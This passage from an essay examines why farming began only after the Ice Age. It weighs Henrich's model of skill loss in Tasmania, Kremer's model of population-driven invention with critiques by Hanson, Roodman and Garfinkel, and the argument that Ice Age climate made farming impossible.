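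He started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. Leaving out children and older people, and assuming that men and women learned different skills, he arrived at about 800 learners. By his equation, a group of that size can keep any skill whose α/β is below about 7.3. But nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian tool, so the figure shows only that the explanation is possible.

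Other archaeologists had suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up because they were better off without them. Grease might have kept out the cold better than clothes, and seals might have been a better source of food than fish. In reply, Henrich compared the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived somewhere even colder and hunted many of the same kinds of animal. The Fuegians fished with nets, lines and barbed spears, shot bone-tipped arrows and sewed capes. Their population was at least twice as large, and they stayed in touch with the South American mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had almost no contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest equipment for getting food. These comparisons make climate an unlikely explanation, but there are too few cases to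 show that isolation was the cause.

Chance is another possible explanation. In a small population, a skill can disappear because the few people who have it die or fail to teach it. Henrich objected that Tasmanians had nearly 4,000 years to reinvent fishing and bone tools, and that accidental losses should not have fallen mainly on the hardest skills. In his model, people may reinvent a hard skill many times, but each time it fades before it spreads far enough for archaeologists to find it. He also cited a 1912 report that the Torres Islanders of Vanuatu, whose ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, had only flimsy bamboo catamarans that were useless for fishing.

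Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute that Tasmanians lost their hardest skills. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the islanders are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and pierced shells for necklaces. They also knew many songs, dances and stories that must have been harder to learn than making bone points.

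The two sides even describe the same boats differently. Vaesen and colleagues count "seaworthy bark canoes" among the difficult things Tasmanians could make, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled through cold water.

The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is also in doubt. One archaeologist has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of butchered seals, although that would not explain why later deposits still contain seal bones but no fish bones. Henrich answered that his argument would hold even if Tasmanians had never fished, because their failure to start would be just as puzzling.

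*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016), a reply to critics, left most of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, but it did say that the bone tools have to be considered as part of a larger set of skills. Wear on some of the tools suggests that people used them to make warm clothing, which is harder than making a bone point. The clothing has not survived, so we can only infer that people stopped making it. The Tasmanian record is good evidence that an isolated population can go without useful tools for thousands of years, but weaker evidence that hard skills decayed there, because some of the missing tools may never have reached the island.

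### Whom people learn from

Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In simulations, the link between population size and skill disappeared when learners copied only their parents or whatever most people did. When learners copied people at random, the link appeared only within a certain range of population sizes. They noted that several studies of small societies report that children learn mainly from their parents.

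Henrich had already considered parents in 2004. If learners copy the best performer a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes:

**Change in average skill per generation = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]**

Unless p is zero, the threshold stays the same and skills change more slowly. This version assumes that, on average, children lose no skill when they copy their parents. But if they lose as much as other learners, the threshold need not rise very far. For example, if half the learners copy their parents, doubling the population restores the original number who copy the best performer.

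The main question is whether people in small societies ever learn from outstanding performers other than their parents. Henrich and colleagues give several examples. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learned from great elephant hunters and famous healers. In the Congo Basin, another researcher compared adults' food taboos with their parents' and found that people had changed their taboos after about age 20. The Khanty of Siberia learn to make skis from their fathers, then experiment and borrow ideas from others. These cases suggest that people often learn from their parents first and from better performers later, so p is probably above zero for most difficult skills.

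Another criticism is of Henrich's assumption that people switch to something simpler when their skill declines. Vaesen and colleagues give the example of people whose nets now catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, who might practise more, trade for food, or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues reply that some losses are less gradual, since an archer who forgets how to make a bowstring has no use for the rest of the bow. Both outcomes are plausible, and the equation does not show which is more likely because it describes how well people perform, not which tools they choose.

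Researchers also disagree about what makes a skill complex. Henrich treated complex skills as ones that are hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead measured how much the parts of a skill depend on one another. Under that definition, larger populations did better only in some conditions. Henrich and colleagues point out that those conditions include the one in the original model, where learners copy the best performer.

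In *Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, Bell (2015) took a rare chance to measure α and β outside a laboratory by studying women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the women's results followed a Gumbel distribution, and the estimates implied that the skill could decay if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had already lost this technique once, after Europeans arrived, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum.

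### Population density and the first symbols

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended Henrich's idea to explain why ornaments, art and finer tools appeared at different times in different regions. In their simulation, learners first copied a parent and could then copy somebody else, and skilled people attracted more learners. People lived in many small groups, and some moved between them. Skills built up further when the groups lived closer together or when more people moved.

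To test this, Powell and his colleagues used the DNA of living people to estimate past population densities. They took Europe's density at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, about 45,000 years ago, as the level that could support such skills, and estimated when other regions reached it. Sub-Saharan Africa had a similar density when signs of modern behaviour first appeared there, but the match was poorer in parts of Asia.

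Vaesen and colleagues responded with a newer genetic study. According to its estimates, the African population was shrinking when the new behaviours appeared there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and the European population was at a historic low when the behaviours appeared in Europe. Vaesen and colleagues also cited work by Richard Klein and others in South Africa that found no link between population size and the appearance of more complex behaviour.

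Henrich and colleagues replied that neither set of genetic estimates measures population size alone. A population divided into groups that seldom mix can preserve its genetic diversity and so look larger, while the isolation makes skills harder to keep. The team therefore trusts the estimates only for regions where people mixed a lot. This is a fair answer to the newer study, but it weakens the original test, because one of the things researchers most need to know is how much people mixed tens of thousands of years ago.

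### Comparing toolkits

Researchers have also compared the toolkits of recent societies, for which they have better population figures. Many use the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt's method, which counts the kinds of tool people use to get food and the distinct parts in each one. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten societies in Oceania, where the sea limits contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Tonga had much more contact than Manus and only about a third more people, and it had 55 kinds of tool while Manus had 28. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and plenty of contact, had only 19. With ten societies, one or two unusual islands can greatly affect the result.

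Mark Collard and his colleagues found a similar link in 45 small-scale farming and herding societies. They did not find it among hunter-gatherers, whose way of life most resembles that of people in the Pleistocene. Vaesen and colleagues list eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Only the Oceanian study and Collard's study of farmers and herders supported population size as the explanation. Four of the others found a link only with environmental risk, on the theory that people make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt or harvest is more dangerous.

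Henrich and colleagues argue that the hunter-gatherer studies used the wrong population sizes. The studies used the size of each named group, but the model concerns the number of people who share knowledge. One study treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although the Shoshone intermarried and held ceremonies together. It also listed the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California separately, although they used the same shell money.

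The population figures were also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared the source that most of these studies relied on with careful estimates for 15 Californian groups, and only one figure matched exactly. For the North Foothill Yokuts, the source gave 360 people and the careful estimate was 3,900. Errors of that size could hide a real effect, so the hunter-gatherer studies don't support the model but are only weak evidence against it. Foragers are the people the model most has to explain, but it is difficult to test on them without a good measure of the contact between them.

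Specialisation could also explain the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time canoe-builder can master harder techniques than someone who also has to fish, farm and build houses. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation reduces the number of people who learn each skill, so it could produce complicated tools for a different reason from Henrich's. Neither positive study accounted for specialisation. Henrich and colleagues answer that people specialise because there is already too much knowledge for one person to learn, which would make specialisation partly a result of cumulative culture. They also cite a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. Specialisation is a less likely explanation there, since everyone has to learn the basic vocabulary.

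### Experiments with small groups

In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and three colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if they made it well. They then made their own tools and could see how well the others in their group had done. Larger groups forgot less of the demonstration and improved the tools more often. Small groups were much more likely to give up the net and make only the arrowhead.

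In an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), participants learned to use image-editing software from either one or five people in the previous "generation". Over ten generations, skill improved steadily among those with five teachers but did not improve among those with one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. The skill declined faster when each learner could watch only one person.

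An earlier experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no effect of group size. Henrich and colleagues think the task was probably too easy. That explanation fits the model, in which even a few learners can keep an easy skill.

The experiments show that the process Henrich described can happen, including the loss of a better tool. They also address part of the criticism of his assumptions, because the players could choose whom to copy and did not always choose the best performer. But they involved a few people for a short time, with no chance to practise for years or trade with a neighbouring group. Comparing groups of 2 and 16 is little help in judging whether 800 Tasmanians could keep a skill that 4,000 people could.

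### Contact between groups

Contact with other groups gives people access to inventions they might never make themselves. When the Khanty began to pull their traditional sledges with snowmobiles, the sledges were too weak. One man made a sturdier kind by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and other Khanty communities copied it. Henrich and colleagues make the same point with the bow. Aboriginal Australians never invented it, though it is hard to believe that nobody on the continent would have found one useful in 50,000 years.

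But more contact is not always better. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared groups of equal size in a computer task that people could approach in different ways. In some groups, everyone could learn from everyone else. Others were split into subgroups with only partial contact. Players in the fully connected groups soon copied the same successful person and stopped exploring other approaches. The partly connected groups kept a greater variety of solutions and used it to reach complex ones that no fully connected group found. In Henrich's equation, constant contact increases N but may reduce β by making everyone's guesses alike.

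This makes it harder to say how contact affected people in the Pleistocene. A skill with α/β = 8 needs only about 1,670 learners to be maintained, and far more people than that must have been alive after the spread out of Africa. If they kept losing such skills, it was probably because too few of them were in touch with one another. Yet by 40,000 years ago some people were obtaining stone from hundreds of kilometres away. Losses in small, isolated groups could explain why beads and bone tools appear at a few early African sites and then vanish. Such losses explain the timing of farming less well, because several distant regions would all have had to become better connected after the Ice Age.

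The equation also doesn't easily explain the speed of later change, because skill depends on the logarithm of N, the number of learners. With four million learners instead of 4,000, people would improve the harder skill about nine times as fast and the easier one less than three times as fast. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the foraging one, although economic output is not the same as skill. To explain that much acceleration, population would need a stronger effect on invention, as it has in the economist Michael Kremer's model, where each additional person may have an idea that everyone can use.

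## How the number of people sets the pace of invention

The long wait before farming may need no special cause. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) argued that more people have more ideas and that better ideas allow more people to live, so growth speeds up. A few million foragers have few new ideas, and those ideas support few extra people, so the next ideas come slowly. Looking back from a later period of fast growth, this early stage seems very long and almost idle. Unlike Henrich's equation, which concerns whether people can keep a difficult skill, Kremer's concerns how often anybody invents a new one.

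### The Malthusian economy

Kremer took half of his argument from Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who wrote about population in 1798. If somebody invents a better fish trap, each family eats more, and more of its children survive. But the river is no bigger, so each additional fisher adds less food than the last. Food per person falls until births equal deaths. After some generations there are more people, each eating about as much as before the trap. Economists call an economy that works like this Malthusian.

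Estimates for the whole world fit the pattern. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) cites the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of average income, which rose 21 per cent, from $467 a year in AD 1 to $566 in 1500. By Kremer's figures, the population grew 150 per cent over the same period, from 170 million to 425 million.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the idea by comparing countries between AD 1 and 1500. If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology should have been more crowded but no richer. Because crowding might itself have led people to improve their technology, they relied on differences that crowding had not caused. In an earlier version of the study, these were the natural productivity of the land and the date when farming began. Better land and technology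 went with significantly denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

This is good evidence for farming societies, although incomes in the year 1000 are hard to estimate and a small effect could have gone undetected. Kremer's argument also requires the result to hold for Ice Age foragers. That extrapolation is fairly safe, because a population that doubled even once every thousand years would have filled the world long before farming began.

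### From people to ideas and back

The other half of the argument is that an idea, unlike food, isn't used up when people share it. Everyone can copy the same fish trap, and inventing it takes no more work for a million users than for a hundred. Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. The relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach you, however slowly. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because Belgians can use what people elsewhere invented.

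In symbols, p is the population and A is the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, Kremer wrote total output as A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because extra workers add less and less. Output per person is then A·p^(α−1). In a Malthusian economy this stays at a constant level, so the population has to rise whenever technology improves:

**Growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ (1 − α)**

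If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Kremer also assumed that each invention improves technology by a given percentage, which makes progress proportional to the number of people:

**Growth rate of technology = g·p**

Here g measures how inventive each person is. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

**Growth rate of population = μp, where μ = g ÷ (1 − α)**

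The number of people added each year is therefore dp/dt = μp², which means that 1/p falls by μ every year. When the population doubles from p to 2p, 1/p falls by 1/(2p), so the doubling takes 1/(2μp) years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A doubling from 5 million takes 100 times as long as a doubling from 500 million, even though people are equally inventive in both cases.

This is hyperbolic growth, and if it continued, the population would become infinite on a definite date. Kremer's fuller model avoids this because technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, after which incomes rise and parents have fewer children.

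Kremer tested the rule against estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for every extra billion people. If technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population, small and large populations would have grown equally fast. The table compares the growth in his data with the growth his estimate of μ implies.

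| Date | People (millions) | People added per year for every million alive, in Kremer's data | The same, by his rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 25,000 BC | 3.3 | 31 | 18 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 336 | 26 |
| 3000 BC | 14 | 657 | 73 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 1,386 | 262 |
| AD 1000 | 265 | 1,886 | 1,389 |
| 1750 | 720 | 4,463 | 3,773 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 8,306 | 8,515 |

The rule works well for the past thousand years and passably for the Ice Age. But between 5000 and 1000 BC, the population in Kremer's full data, which include more dates than the table, grew 4 to 19 times as fast as the rule implies. By the rule, doubling from 5 million takes about 19,000 years and doubling from 500 million about 190, which is 100 times as fast. In Kremer's data the two doublings took roughly 1,500 and 250 years, so the second was only 6 times as fast. He noticed signs of a break around 200 BC and suggested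 that before then people had been settling new land or were still evolving. The obvious alternative is that farming itself raised the growth rate by more than the number of people can explain.

### Counting person-years

If ideas come in proportion to people, calendar years are a poor measure of the delay. A year with four million people alive offers far fewer chances of an invention than a year with 700 million. Person-years account for this by counting each year once for every person alive in it. The totals below are sums of Kremer's population figures over time, assuming steady growth between his dates.

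| Period | Calendar years | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 290,000 | 590 billion |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1750 | 11,750 | 715 billion |
| 1750 to 1990 | 240 | 410 billion |

The period before farming was about 25 times as long as the period between farming and industry in calendar years, but slightly shorter in person-years. The last 28,500 years before farming, when people were already painting caves, contained only about 100 billion person-years, roughly as many as the world's population lived between 1968 and 1990.

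The totals also support the suggestion in Katja Grace's list that people did little thinking in total before the first known rope. People lived about 70 billion person-years between 50,000 and 28,000 years ago, compared with about 250 billion between 1900 and 1990. If the population figures are roughly right, much of the apparent idleness of the Ice Age is due to how few people there were.

### Regions that the sea cut off

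World history has happened only once, so Kremer also looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. He assumed they all started with the same technology and population density. The larger regions would then have had more people, and by his rule their technology should have advanced faster.

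| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set μ) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. Flinders Island has only about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the technological ranking of the four inhabited regions would match their order of size by chance only once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included.

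That calculation is less convincing because the regions differ in more than size. A larger landmass also tends to have more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate, which could produce the same order even if population had no effect on ideas. Putting Tasmania last also relies partly on its lost bone tools, and archaeologists disagree about how much those tools mattered.

The predicted densities fit less well than the ranking. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needed a μ about six times his estimate from world population. Even then, the predicted density for the Americas was less than a sixth of the real one. He thought poor data, differences in land quality and limited contact across the Sahara might account for some of the gap, but he accepted that the simple equation might also contribute to it.

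### One accelerating curve or several steady ones

Growth could also have sped up in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the source of the doubling times that Bostrom cites, divides history into hunting, farming and industry. World output grows at a constant rate in each mode until a faster one takes over. The change to farming was sharp, which Hanson attributes to hunters and farmers competing for the same land and labour. The change to industry was more gradual because better farms freed workers for factories, and better factories supplied the farms.

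Hanson's three-mode formula differed from the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple hyperbola. But his formula has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so his would fit better even if growth had been smooth. Kremer's growth rates are stronger evidence for a farming mode, because they show no clear upward trend during most of the farming era. Between 5000 BC and AD 1000, they mostly scatter around 760 extra people a year for every million alive, which is about the rate implied by the farming mode's doubling time of 909 years.

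Kremer disliked models with sharp breaks because they seldom predict when a break will happen. He also objected that they treat most of history as stagnation, despite the invention of the wheel, the plough and the compass. Hanson partly answers him by suggesting that a faster mode of growth might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that people might be more likely to discover it as the economy grows. In either case, the number of people could help determine when farming began, even if growth did not accelerate beforehand.

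Hanson's doubling time for hunters, 224,000 years, has very little support. It depends on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million some 750,000 years ago. Roodman checked the second and found what looks like an arithmetic error. Multiplying the density and land area in the original paper gives 9.65 million people, more than twice the world population that Kremer gives for 10,000 BC.

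Roodman kept the single curve but added random shocks. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy raised to a power B, with a constant rate of decay. If B is 0, large and small economies grow equally fast, and if B is 1, growth follows Kremer's rule. For world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so growth accelerates but less steeply than Kremer thought. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a similar range, equivalent to 0.5 to 0.75.

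Most of the actual figures since 10,000 BC lie near the middle of the range that Roodman's fitted model predicts, though growth was higher than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been lower since 1960. On the model's account, the length of the delay was partly luck, because an early shock, such as a plague or a lucky invention, affects all later growth. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) notes that growth takes off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the model's reruns from 10,000 BC.

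The model does much worse over a longer period. When Roodman fitted it to estimates going back to one million BC, it gave a 98 per cent chance that growth would never take off. Human history may really have been an unlikely success, and only a species that succeeded could ask about it. But Roodman thinks the model surely omits something important. He suggests that language changed how technology grew, so a single set of numbers cannot describe the time before and after it. If so, population growth alone does not explain the longest part of the delay.

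### Guesses about ancient populations

Kremer's population figures for the period after 200 BC come partly from Roman and Chinese censuses, while his earlier figures come from archaeology and anthropology. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier. Roodman found that estimates usually agree because researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. The estimate of one million people in 300,000 BC comes from Edward Deevey, who in 1960 assumed 12 people per thousand square kilometres and an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres.

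Estimates of ancient populations differ enough to change the apparent pattern of growth. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people and Deevey gives 86.5 million. By Deevey's figures, the population grew rapidly in the first few thousand years of farming, then at less than a sixth of that rate for the next 4,000 years. Yet when Kremer repeated his test with Deevey's figures, he found almost exactly the same relationship between population and growth. The fast growth of recent centuries dominates the calculation, so the test is nearly useless for distinguishing a smooth acceleration from a jump in 8000 BC.

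Garfinkel therefore ran a similar test on figures that stop before the Industrial Revolution. He found no significant link between population size and growth rate from 10,000 BC to about 1750. A link appeared when he gave longer intervals more weight, but it came mostly from one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC. He also looked at studies that estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Most show a short burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or falls.

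Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. Random errors in ancient population figures should hide a link between population size and growth rather than create one. An underestimate at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly, the opposite of what he found. His defence does not apply to errors in the same direction, which authors who copy each other can easily share.

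In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that growth accelerated continuously. He thought a series of jumps needs more assumptions than a single noisy curve, and he checked whether growth could have been constant since farming began. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would mean about 13,000-fold growth in the 10,000 years before that, far more than errors in the data could hide. But Christiano conceded that the result depends on the figure for AD 1. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is much easier to believe. Kremer's figures show the population growing about 40-fold over that period.

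Roodman added that growth accelerates whenever the exponent is above 0, so it could have accelerated even if Kremer's value of 1 is wrong. Garfinkel's own estimate for the years before 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but is compatible with a gentler acceleration, steady growth, or a slight slowdown.

Population also fails to explain which countries led. Garfinkel points out that Britain industrialised while China, with about 30 times as many people, made very little technical progress. Kremer allowed for such cases by letting inventiveness vary with income and institutions, and expected the differences to average out over long periods. Christiano likewise treats a lead of a few centuries as noise. That is reasonable for a theory covering 300,000 years, but it leaves unexplained why industry began in Britain.

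The population record is too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly before the Industrial Revolution, so the case for Kremer's view of the delay depends more on his reasoning about people and ideas than on his statistics. That reasoning also has a weak point.

### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simple rule assumes that an invention improves technology by the same percentage however much people already know. In 1992 the economist Charles Jones questioned this. If people find the easiest ideas first, a thousand inventors today may improve technology by a smaller percentage than a thousand inventors did in the past. His version of the equation is:

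**Growth rate of technology = g·p ÷ A^(1−φ)**

When φ is 1, this is the same as Kremer's rule. When φ is less than 1, each percentage improvement takes more work as technology advances. In a Malthusian economy, though, better technology also brings more people. Allowing for both effects, the growth rate of population is proportional to p raised to this power:

**1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ)**

If α is two-thirds and φ is 0, the power is two-thirds. Growth still accelerates, because the additional people more than offset the added difficulty, but doubling from 5 million takes only about 22 times as long as doubling from 500 million. Kremer accepted this version and thought it consistent with his evidence.

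A low enough φ removes the acceleration. Roodman cites a study of American research between 1930 and 2015, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that implies a φ of about −2.1. With that φ and an α of two-thirds, the power is very slightly below 0, so a Malthusian population would grow at an almost constant rate however large it became. Garfinkel similarly objects that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its main numbers comes from recent data.

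Roodman replies that tools, buildings and education increase with output, as population does, and when they all grow together, growth can accelerate even though each new idea is harder to find. His fit to the past 12,000 years also shows no clear sign that ideas became harder to find overall. Improving a fish trap may well have been nothing like research in a modern laboratory, so the American estimate does not refute Kremer. But nobody knows the value of φ for the Ice Age, and the claim that the delay is just the slow start of an accelerating process depends on it.

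Whether φ is 1 or less than 1 matters even more after people leave the Malthusian economy. If φ is 1 and the population stops growing, technology keeps improving at a constant rate. If φ is less than 1, progress slows unless the number of inventors keeps rising. In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate of technology is then the population growth rate divided by 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5, a population growing by 1 per cent a year improves its technology by 2 per cent a year. Progress sped up in the past because better technology led to more inventors, and there is no reason for it to keep speeding up where better technology no longer has that effect. Forecasts of growth with artificial intelligence therefore depend heavily on whether machines could take the place of extra inventors.

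### Why the change was farming

Kremer's model predicts a long wait, but not that farming would end it. His equations represent technology as a single number. Farming would have increased that number, but so would better traps, boats or food stores.

Christiano suggested why a switch from finding food to growing it might produce a jump in growth. The amount of food people can find goes up and down without much of a trend, while the amount they grow can keep rising. Total growth therefore speeds up sharply once farms supply a large share of the food. This would explain the burst of growth after 5000 BC that Kremer's rule misses, but it assumes that farms already exist.

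The equations also predict dates very imprecisely. With one million people in 300,000 BC and Kremer's estimate of μ, the population would have become infinite in about 109,000 BC. Starting instead with his figure of four million people in 10,000 BC, the same calculation gives about AD 37,700. Errors in the ancient figures, or a few early disasters, could therefore move the predicted take-off by tens of thousands of years.

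Counting person-years makes the timing harder to explain. People lived about 590 billion person-years before 10,000 BC without starting a farming economy, as far as anyone knows. By 3000 BC, after only about 40 billion more, they had started farming independently in several parts of the world. This may be partly because later people had more knowledge to build on. But by Kremer's rule, an isolated region with half as many people takes twice as long to make the same progress, so the Americas should have fallen far behind the Old World. Kremer suggests that farming in the Americas may have been a cluster of related inventions, each making the next easier. That might explain why farming spread quickly there once it had begun, but not why people on both sides of the ocean began only after the Ice Age.

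## How Ice Age climate held back farming

The end of the Ice Age changed growing conditions on every inhabited continent at about the same time. That could explain why people who had no contact with one another began to farm within the same few thousand years. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argued that the Ice Age climate was too changeable, too dry and too low in carbon dioxide for anyone to live by farming. They also argued that once these obstacles disappeared in the Holocene, competition between groups made farming compulsory in the long run.

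This argument works only if learning to farm took more than a century, because otherwise people would have managed it during some calm spell in the Ice Age. It also fails if learning took 50,000 years, because that alone would explain the delay. In the Middle East, one of the fastest cases, people went from simple hunting and gathering to settled farming villages in about 4,000 years.

### Sudden swings in climate

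Much of the evidence comes from a core drilled through the Greenland ice sheet. The oxygen in each layer of ice indicates how warm the climate was when the snow fell, and the calcium indicates how much dust was in the air. Even in ice 80,000 years old, researchers can detect events that lasted little more than a decade. During the last Ice Age, the temperature repeatedly rose or fell quickly, and warm or cold spikes lasting a decade or two often interrupted the longer swings. Richerson and colleagues count about 15 large swings, but the Holocene has had none on that scale.

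The climate swings in Greenland matter for the history of farming only if they also reached places where crops could grow. Sediments off the coast of central California suggest that they did. Water temperatures there varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Pollen from a lake in southern Italy and Arabian Sea sediments that reflect monsoon strength also record changes that match those in Greenland.

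Even in today's calmer climate, weather destroys about 10 per cent of a country's crops, by one estimate, and between 10 and 40 per cent in individual Mexican states. If the Ice Age made weather in farming latitudes more variable by as much as it did in Greenland, farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can feed a village through the winter, but is little help against several bad harvests in a row.

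Foragers could cope with a changeable climate better than farmers because they did not depend on one or two plants. Native Californians, for example, ate acorns from several kinds of oak and turned to the less popular kinds when their favourites failed. In such a climate, some wild plant will usually do well, but nobody can predict which, so there is little reason to spend years improving one.

The longer climate swings also held back farming. People who begin to live mainly on plants need many generations to learn how to remove poisons and which foods make up for the lack of protein, and to change how they divide their work and when they move camp. In the Ice Age, the climate changed faster than wild plants could spread to new areas, so a community that had begun to rely on a local grass could lose it long before its descendants had learned to farm.

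### Thin air for plants and little rain

Plants need carbon dioxide to grow. The Ice Age atmosphere contained about 190 parts per million, low enough to limit growth, compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants also lost more water for each unit of carbon they gained, at a time when large areas were already very dry. Leaves lose water through the same pores that take in carbon dioxide, and fossil leaves from the Ice Age have more pores than later ones. One set of simulations suggests that plants and soils on land held 33 to 60 per cent less carbon at the coldest point of the Ice Age than in the Holocene.

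Drought and low carbon dioxide would also have left fewer places where farming was possible, and those places would have been farther apart. Useful techniques would therefore have taken longer to spread between them.

Richerson and colleagues could not tell which of these obstacles mattered most, but a late cold spell offers a partial test. Foragers in the Levant had settled in villages by about 14,500 years ago, during a warm and fairly stable period. The cold returned between 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, with about ten abrupt swings between warmer and colder conditions, and many of the villagers became mobile again. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so a lack of it cannot explain why they gave up their villages. The unstable climate could explain it, but the cold alone might have been enough.

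This sequence also counts against an older theory that hunger during the cold spell forced people to start growing food, because domestication followed the return of warmth and stability.

### Why farming wins once it is possible

A stable climate would allow people to farm, but it does not explain why nearly everyone eventually did. Richerson and colleagues think the reason is a "competitive ratchet", in which each group that gets more food from its land puts pressure on its neighbours to do the same.

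Suppose some foragers in a region start eating more seeds. Seeds feed more people per square kilometre than game does, so their numbers grow. They still hunt, and with more hunters, large animals become too scarce to support neighbours who live by hunting alone. The neighbours can copy the seed-eaters, move away or fight a larger group. Each further step towards farming has the same effect, so farming can spread even if it makes no one's life easier.

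In the Holocene, people who took up farming seldom gave it up. Farming spread from the Middle East to the Atlantic coast of Europe in about 4,000 years. The exceptions included people in southern Sweden, who abandoned farming between 2,400 and 1,800 years ago, and some people in the deserts of western North America.

Native Californians and Aboriginal Australians are harder to explain, because they had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived, although much of California has a climate like that of the Middle East. Richerson and colleagues reply that both peoples were moving towards farming, but later than others. Californians began to grind small seeds in quantity about 4,500 years ago and to rely on acorns about 2,800 years ago. That may be right, but a prediction about "the long run" is weak if 11,000 years is not long enough to test it. The evidence better supports a strong tendency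 towards farming than the claim that farming was compulsory.

### The separate origins of farming

If climate was the main obstacle, people should have started farming in several places after the Ice Age ended, and nowhere before. Richerson and colleagues identify seven well-understood centres where people domesticated plants independently. The people in each centre began with local species and had no farming neighbours at the time. The table gives dates for four of these centres.

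| Centre | Early crops | Years ago | Years after the Holocene began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | Wheat and barley | about 11,500 | 200 |
| Central Mexico | Squash, then maize | about 10,000 (squash), 6,200 (maize) | 1,700 and 5,500 |
| North China | Millet | before 8,500 | less than 3,200 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and squash | about 6,000 | 5,700 |

The other three are south China, Africa south of the Sahara and the south-central Andes. New Guinea and Amazonia probably belong on the list too, but few plant remains survive in either. Later counts are higher. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies get their food, puts the number at eleven or more. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance* cites up to 19 areas, with farming starting in all of them between 12,000 and 4,000 years ago.

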